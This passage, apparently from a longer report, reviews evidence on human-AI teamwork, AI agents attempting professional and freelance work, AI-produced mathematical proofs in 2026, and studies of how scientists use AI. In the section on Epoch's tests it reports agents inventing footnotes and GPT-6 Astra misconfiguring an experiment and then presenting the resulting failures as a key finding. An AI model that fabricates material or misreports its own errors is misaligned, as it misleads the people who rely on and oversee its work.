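Freestyle players were enthusiasts who practised working with their machines. For more ordinary users and tasks, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary. It covers 106 experiments, with 370 separate results, that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. That difference is small, but chance is unlikely to explain it. Malone told MIT Sloan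 that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

Two of the experiments they discuss show how this happens. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews in one and classify pictures of birds in the other. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent, and the last two marginal contributions in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Added by people | Added by AI |
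|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | −4 | 14 |
| Pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | 17 | 9 |

On the hotel reviews, participants would have scored 73 per cent if they had always followed the AI. They sometimes overruled it, and scored 69 per cent because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The AI also scored 73 per cent on the bird pictures, but there the participants were better at the task than the AI and could usually tell when its advice was worth taking. They corrected more errors than they introduced, which raised the score to 90 per cent.

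Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole collection, with gains from teaming up where people alone beat the AI and losses where the AI alone beat people. There were also losses on decision-making tasks. Teams did better at creating content, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

Freestyle chess is an exception to this pattern, because the machine was the stronger player and people still helped. People will therefore not necessarily drag down more teams as AI improves. The collection is also old for this subject, and most of the systems in it were narrow classifiers, not general models that can explain themselves and answer questions. Because experimenters tend to choose tasks that both people and AI can attempt, the average does not describe the mix of work in an economy.

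Knowing when to trust the machine is still a problem with general models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access gained only a small part of its advantage.

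Another group of researchers got a much better result by collecting diagnoses from doctors and AI models separately and combining them by a fixed statistical rule, instead of having a doctor weigh the AI's advice. In their study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Doctors and AI models tended to go wrong on different cases, so their errors partly cancelled out.

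Suppose three judges are each right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2 per cent) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent), which makes 89.6 per cent. If all three fail on exactly the same questions, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. Mistakes that judges tend to make together are called correlated errors. A person who is less accurate than an AI can therefore still improve the combined answer if that person's mistakes are on different questions. But the cases in the diagnosis study were written summaries, and somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

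### AI alone against paid professionals

Most recent tests measure whether an AI can do a professional's job alone, rather than as part of a team with people. Results vary greatly with how clearly the task is defined. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, notes that models matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic job tasks, soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

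In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch tested AI on three messier jobs from the office. An AI agent built a working copy of the web page for an economic model, but many of the copy's predictions were wrong. An article written by AI still had so many small errors after about forty comments that rewriting it from scratch looked easier. Another agent made up the footnotes when moving a finished article from one website to another. The researcher gave AI no more than a 10 per cent chance of being able to do each job by the end of the year, and even odds by dates that ranged from late 2027 to early 2029, depending on the job.

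By October, Epoch had turned this into a larger test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then marked the work against the standards it applies to its own staff, with 100 per cent meaning that it could safely hand the task over to the model.

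The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

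A model's score can rise a long way before any task is safe to hand over to it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65 per cent, the model meets all ten about 1 per cent of the time. At 82 per cent it does so 14 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, but most of the useful improvement still tends to come when the score is already high.

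Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for any plan to let AI systems check their own results.

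Epoch's staff wrote the tasks, set the standard and did the marking, so "employee level" means the level of one small research organisation. An AI also gets no credit for a draft that a person could fix in ten minutes. The test's main advantage is that the tasks were real work. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on most first attempts, Epoch dropped that task from the test and began to automate part of it in its daily work.

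Results on freelance work show a similar pattern over a longer period. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that paid professionals have already completed, and human judges decide whether an AI's version is at least as good. When the index was released, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a best result of 15.8 per cent, by Claude Fable 5, about double the 8.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8. That agent still failed on more than four projects in five, but the best result has risen about sixfold since the index's release, so the first figure is already out of date.

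Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an essay that introduces a test called TastyBench, explains that researchers who choose better experiments learn more from the same amount of computing. The claim in the essay's title no longer holds on at least some tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and a fixed coding agent ran them, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts.

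That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model nine months before Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026 would have been less than a third as efficient as the best expert, which means AI overtook the best expert in well under a year.

*TasteVal* is also relevant to the computing bottleneck in the economic models. If computing power for experiments were the only limit on AI research, a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency would have the same effect as 2.3 times as many machines.

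This result is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that research design was a weak point. The difference may be partly due to what was graded. *TasteVal* measured progress per unit of computing on problems its designers supplied, whereas Epoch's staff also judged whether an idea was new and whether a report picked out what mattered. An AI could be better than any of the experts at reaching an answer and still be poor at judging which answers a colleague would care about.

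### More projects, but no more papers

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a direct test of whether help with some steps of research leads to more finished work. In March 2026 the company began recruiting quantitative social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. It gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) puts the total recruited in the United States and Canada at 1,208, of whom 248 already used such agents and formed a separate group. That leaves about 560 for the control group.

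The researchers who received Claude Code used AI more for several steps of their work.

| Step | With Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

They also started 14 per cent more empirical projects. But after six months they had not submitted or posted more papers, and their work did not score higher for quality. *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean press report, identifies obtaining data and writing as the remaining bottlenecks. A coding agent may do little to help a researcher who is waiting for a government office to release records.

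This is weaker evidence against AI than it may seem, because a social science paper often takes years, and a project begun in April would rarely be ready by September. In a recruitment notice apparently for the same trial, Lyttelton and Wilmers, two of the trial's authors, asked for people with an empirical paper from the previous six months. Many of them would have been starting new projects, with nothing close to submission.

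The difference in use between the two groups was also small. Suppose that cleaning, analysis and checks take 30 per cent of the time spent on a paper, and that an agent halves this. Each paper then takes 15 per cent less time, and a researcher with no other delays could finish about 18 per cent more papers. If only an extra tenth of the group works this way, the group's average output rises by less than 2 per cent, which is almost certainly too little for a trial of this size to detect. On these figures, the 14 per cent rise in new projects is surprisingly large. Perhaps the agent also changed how people who already used AI worked, or made projects easier to start, including some that nobody will finish.

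The trial shows why random assignment matters. When chance decided who got a coding agent, those who got one did not post more papers than the others, at least within six months. Anthropic's earlier survey had found that researchers who already used coding agents posted more papers than those who didn't, a difference that a reader could easily have credited to the agents. The trial's result is more believable because Anthropic sells Claude Code and had reason to hope for a different one.

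### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is a better case for AI, partly because the result follows closely from the task. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared this practice with one in which an AI gave each image a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read those with the highest scores.

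With AI, screening detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. *Gaming the Future* welcomes this kind of increase in the machine's share of the work, where the results also improve.

Detection rates alone can mislead, because some tumours found by screening would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which were either missed by screening or grew quickly afterwards. These were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was only about a dozen cases among the roughly 53,000 women in each group, and could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that screening with AI is at least no worse by this measure, but only weak evidence that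 it is better. It will take longer to find out whether it prevents deaths.

The trial had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it can't be used to calculate how much the remaining radiologists contributed. Reading a mammogram is a decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that on decision tasks, people and AI working together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The trial's designers avoided some of that difficulty by settling in advance how many radiologists would look at each image, which is an example of what Kasparov called a better process.

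### From a trial to a civilisation

The claim in *Gaming the Future* is about how much all machines together contribute to everything people and machines do. A trial removes one tool from a few hundred people while everyone else keeps it. In the social science trial, even the control group had AI, and at least a quarter of its members used it for each of the three steps. Such trials provide little evidence about what would happen if all AI disappeared, which would also take away the software, search engines and data services that both groups used.

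Giving a tool to everyone can also have different effects from giving it to 400 people. Anthropic's earlier survey report warned that coding agents could add to the congestion in academic publishing. Journals can probably find room if one researcher writes 14 per cent more papers, but if all researchers do, editors and reviewers have to work harder or reject more. A trial can also understate a tool's benefits, because firms and laboratories may need years to reorganise around it, and six months is too short to measure whatever they gain by doing so.

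Using AI may also change people's abilities. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for those who had not. Over a career, losses like this would reduce what people can do alone, so the AI's marginal contribution would rise even if the person and AI together solved no more problems than before.

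At the rate in *TasteVal*, the best model becomes four times as efficient at choosing experiments during a six-month trial, so any measurement of AI ability is soon out of date. Findings about people and institutions should last longer. Doctors and hotel-review readers misjudged when to trust a machine, which could remain true with much better machines, and slow access to data doesn't depend on the model.

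People also did work in these experiments that none of the scores include. They chose the chess tournaments' rules, the medical cases and the research problems, and in most of the tests they judged whether the answers were good enough. Holding this work constant keeps the comparison fair, but a civilisation has to choose problems and judge answers continually.

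## The record of solved problems in mathematics

If machines are starting to do more of civilisation's problem-solving than people, the evidence should be easiest to count in mathematics. Mathematicians settle much of what a problem is, and what would count as solving it, beforehand, while people in most jobs work this out as they go along. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. They word each problem so exactly that there is little room to argue later about what a solution must show, and solutions come with names and dates.

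Computers can also check the answers. A person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose, and a small program tests whether every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Experts still have to read the theorem's statement, because Lean also accepts a correct proof of the wrong theorem (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). For the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026, checking the translation into Lean meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*).

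### From unit distances to exotic spheres

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than n, so that for any fixed δ above zero it eventually falls below n^(1+δ). On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. noze reports that the model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, so the average number of neighbours at distance one from each point keeps increasing as the arrangement grows.

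In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5 after a colleague suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture stated that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, then a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere. Several other mathematicians soon verified the counterexample.

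AI solved its first Millennium problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and had a proof 88 hours after the first agent started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

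On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a function that governs how irregularly the prime numbers are spread lie on a single line. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the code the next day, and Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Hours after the announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shown to some colleagues months before. Mathematicians were still working through his draft in late November.

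On 4 December, OpenAI released six papers by an internal model that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture stated that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously with a sphere can also be matched with it smoothly. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched with the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

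### OpenAI's October release

Famous problems are a biased sample because companies announce the ones they solve. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful for counting because it includes the number of problems attempted. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers, in 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the best early breakdown of the release, and the counts below are calculated from its percentages.

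| | Approximate number | Share of the 372 | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem fully solved | 234 | 63% | 6% |
| Special cases solved | 100 | 27% | 3% |
| Complete Lean proof | 156 | 42% | 4% |

The model fully solved about one problem in seventeen. Leech and colleagues find the overall success rate astonishing, but point out that it is well below the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a search through many candidates can find, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

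*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Within four days of the release, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier research. However, people could not have read all 722 papers in four days, and readers have probably found more errors since. Some papers also depend on others. The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would invalidate the proof.

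OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If that average covers only the successes, and failed attempts cost as much, each result cost about eleven times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even the higher figure is about what a university pays a mathematician for a month or two. In August, OpenAI had put the cost of each of its ten results at under $2,000, and Willison (2026) noticed that it did not give the number of failures.

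The release's most striking result is a proof that the zeta function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The hypothesis puts that limit at 1/2. For the primes below 10¹⁶, a limit of 7/8 allows the standard estimate of their number to be wrong by roughly 10¹⁴, and a limit of 1/2 by roughly 10⁸. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they could lie. The result did not come from the standard procedure and presumably cost much more. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

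### What people did

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People could hardly have done less during the work itself, but mathematicians had found and posed the problems, in some cases decades earlier.

People did equally little when Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean over eleven days in August. According to Anthropic, staff occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The central ideas were still human, because people had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

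A mathematician's guidance plays a larger part. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge decided where to look, starting with simpler mathematics and then moving to an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

People sometimes do most of their work after the AI has produced a result. In August, Claude reached a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, though not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, after a request from a member of Anthropic's staff. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of its mathematicians, then studied the work to see what was new and how it fitted with earlier research. Meanwhile, Claude and a third employee translated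 the result into Lean.

AI solutions can also draw on people's earlier ideas. OpenAI's papers disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in two ways, one of which uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined to study four-dimensional spaces. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison welcomes the result and invites readers to use their own AIs to write a Lean proof of the lasagna-module argument. The other argument already has a Lean proof.

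These cases don't show that human guidance is disappearing as problems get harder. Single prompts produced most of the October results, but people chose directions while the machines worked on the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs. The records also don't show how much worse the machines would have done alone, because nobody ran the same search without the guidance.

### Navier–Stokes by effort, effect and income

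The Navier–Stokes proof is the case with the fullest public record, so it is a good one for trying out effort, marginal effect and income as measures of contribution.

The agents worked far more hours on the project than people did. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours would total 880,000 hours, or about a century, though not all of them ran from the start. If 50 employees had worked for all 88 hours, their share would be about 0.5 per cent. The comparison changes if the count starts in 1934, when Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a weaker sense. Five mathematicians working full-time on the problem since then would also have worked nearly 880,000 hours, and the agents could read much of what mathematicians had written about it.

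The marginal effect of a contribution depends on which contribution one removes. OpenAI staff selected the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful findings between groups. Without these decisions, the agents might have taken much longer or failed.

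Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, may also have influenced OpenAI's work from outside the company. They had been working with AI on a related problem, and Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to the version of the problem with an outside force after learning of their work. OpenAI replies that it had only heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, that it gave its agents all four official versions of the question, and that neither staff nor agents saw the pair's work before publication. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour prompted the whole effort, so the proof would probably have come later if Alpöge and Buckmaster had been doing something else that summer.

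The same two people's work makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's system made a large difference. Williams reports that on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they presented a stronger solution of their own. Without OpenAI's system, the solution would have come only weeks later if they would have found theirs anyway, but the delay would have been longer if they learned something from OpenAI's proof. Removing all AI might have delayed it much more, because both teams used AI and people alone had not solved the problem in 90 years.

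If contribution is measured by income, the AI agents contributed nothing. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize and that it spent millions of dollars on computing. The people involved drew their salaries. The company presumably gained reputation, which may be worth more than the prize, but no account divides that gain between the agents and the staff.

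### What forecasters expected in 2025

In the late summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of specialists and skilled forecasters, asked when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Their forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least even odds and another quarter giving 10 per cent or less.

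OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed. The experts look badly wrong, though the question's terms excuse part of the error. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised the solution, which its rules do not allow until at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster on the panel, explains that this rule alone led him to put the chance by 2027 at 2 per cent. The institute cannot recognise a proof from September 2026 before late 2028, so he will be right about that date. His figure for 2030 was 40 per cent, twice the experts' median.

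The experts' reasons are a better test than their numerical forecasts, because the two-year rule does not affect the reasons. Many experts with low forecasts argued that the problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI could not produce. This claim about AI's ability was wrong. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Journalists later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but wrong about which company would solve it.

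Forecasters outside the panel were no bolder. In November 2025, the median forecast on the site Metaculus for the next solution of a Millennium problem, by anyone, was September 2031 (isinlor, 2020). Williams reports that even after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave only a 10 per cent chance of another Millennium solution by the end of 2026. Williams also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. One miss proves little, because events with a 10 per cent chance do happen. But these forecasts all underestimated the pace of progress, including those made after the surprise of the Navier–Stokes proof.

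### Understanding and credit

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians' real goal is understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

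The Riemann proof, ten weeks later, was an extreme example of what worried them. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Lean can confirm 17 million lines of code without anyone learning whether they contain either. Alpöge described his attempt at a readable version, which ran to over 250,000 pages, as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

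One reply is that understanding can come later. Scientific American reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster had a Lean-checked proof of their earlier result on fluids before they had a clear account of it, and then worked through it step by step to write a version other researchers could follow. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results that AI produces. But explanation is slow. If a specialist needed two weeks to digest each of the 722 October papers, reading them all would take about 30 years of one person's working time. Understanding could then become a bottleneck task, limited by how fast people can read.

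Whether this matters depends on whether mathematicians value understanding for itself or for the further results it leads to. Machines that build directly on Lean proofs may need much less of it to get those results, but if understanding is itself the goal, an unexplained proof leaves most of the work undone. *Gaming the Future* doesn't settle the question, because it measures intelligence by the problems it solves, and by that measure an unreadable proof counts as much as one a student could follow.

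Like the medallists, an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble objected. It asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, TechSpot reports. Outsiders can't examine or use such a model, and OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but declined this request, arguing that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it to develop better tools for those fields. Open problems are good tests in one respect, because no finished answer can have leaked into the training data. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes dispute left researchers wondering whether they could safely use a company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

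There is also no settled way of giving credit. OpenAI wrote that its system had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Alpöge, in the statement Yates quotes, wrote that he had discovered the Riemann proof, "working with Claude". People compete for credit too. OpenAI offered Alpöge and Buckmaster a joint announcement, and recognises that they were first with their own result on fluids without viscosity.

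There is a good case for reserving authorship for people, who can answer questions, correct mistakes and lose their reputations. But author lists would give later historians an unreliable measure of AI's share of the work, because a paper that named only people would leave out the AI, one that named only a model would leave out the people who guided it, and one that named only a company would leave out both. A short statement of which people or models chose the problem, had the main ideas and checked the proof would be more useful.

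### Answers that are hard to check

The features that make solved problems in mathematics easy to count also make mathematics unusually easy for AI. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. In 100 attempts, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution. A reliable checker lets the user discard the failures and keep a correct solution. Without a checker, the user has 100 plausible answers, and one picked at random has only a 5 per cent chance of being right.

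Checking also helps with training, because developers can let a model practise on many problems and reward it automatically whenever the checker accepts a proof. In 2025, some of the more confident experts in LEAP's survey gave similar reasons, saying that mathematics is verifiable and has a clear structure. A business plan or a law has no such checker, and its results may take years to appear. Laboratory scientists can test their answers, but each test takes time and materials.

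Some other work does resemble mathematics in these respects. Williams suggests that proving the Riemann hypothesis may require abilities similar to those needed for improving AI models, in which case the mathematical results could foreshadow faster progress in AI. But Williams also considers the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

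There is already some evidence that AI's abilities are uneven. In September, GPT-6 Astra translated OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours. Soon afterwards, Epoch AI tested the same model on Epoch's own office work and would have rejected or sent back every piece the model produced.

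## Records of AI use in science, software and business

Biologists, programmers and shopkeepers have no agreed lists of open problems like those in mathematics, so nobody can count how many of their problems AI has solved. But AI companies have records of what people ask their systems to do. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a large study of how scientists use AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI also measured how much of their own research their agents were doing. These records are good evidence of where people use AI but much weaker evidence of how much it contributes to their work.

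### Three studies of scientists

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, all from consumer accounts. Software sorted the sessions using a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 disciplines, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, whom EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes as mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences.

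*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined a plan for academic researchers. Of these scientists, 251 also answered a survey. Software sorted these messages too, and nobody at OpenAI read them. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the sorting by hand, a criticism reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026).

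*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, started from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The researchers removed private and educational use, kept the occupations in which research is concentrated, and then picked out the scientific work. They added an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, such as those that predict protein structures, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

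All three samples probably lean towards enthusiasts. OpenAI's scientists had signed up for the product. Google found its survey respondents through online panels, and Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may be overrepresented on those panels. In Anthropic's data, computer scientists account for about a third of the research sessions on Claude Code but only 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers.

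### What scientists hand over

Anthropic compared the sessions with estimates of how researchers spend their time. The figures below are percentages.

| Activity | Researchers' time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6 | 33.7 | 48.1 |
| Data gathering | 28.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Relative to how they spend their working hours, scientists use Claude more for analysing data and less for gathering data or forming hypotheses. Yet the scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas first and data gathering second in importance to their results. Gathering data is often physical work. The low figure for ideas may partly result from how sessions are labelled, because a scientist can have an idea during a session labelled as analysis. Anthropic also suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas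 or think AI is not yet good at it.

OpenAI's records look similar. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that reading and learning make up 28 per cent of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27 per cent.

To estimate how much of the work AI could do, Anthropic had a language model score AI's ability at each task. AI was used two to four times as much on tasks in the top fifth as the time researchers spend on them would predict, and hardly at all on those in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks. This gives the scores some support, but they are still a model's estimates, and nobody tested AI on all 7,262 tasks. Based on these scores, AI used to the full could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of the hours that researchers put into a new study, with a median of 38 per cent.

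Anthropic's economic model turns such estimates into scenarios. If AI's current abilities were fully used, output would rise to 2.02 times its present level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science. If AI did every non-physical step, output in these two fields would rise 15- or 16-fold. By the speed-up formula, a 16-fold rise means people still do about 6 per cent of the original work. The figure applies only to these two disciplines, which involve very little laboratory work, though 新智元's headline applies it to the whole world's research output. In a field where physical steps take 40 per cent of the hours, the same formula gives at most a 2.5-fold rise. Anthropic's report presents these results as scenarios, not forecasts, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

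Scientists' estimates of how much AI now speeds up their work vary widely. Those in OpenAI's survey thought they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality, and that coding would take them nearly three times as long without it. Those in Google's survey reported saving almost seven hours a week, which would mean doing about 47 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, a gain of about 18 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the samples and the questions, since scientists could do certain tasks twice as fast and still gain much less over a whole week.

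Either estimate could also be wrong. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quotes, doubts that people, especially AI enthusiasts, can judge their own productivity. In Anthropic's randomised trial with social scientists, those who received a coding agent had not posted more papers than the others after six months.

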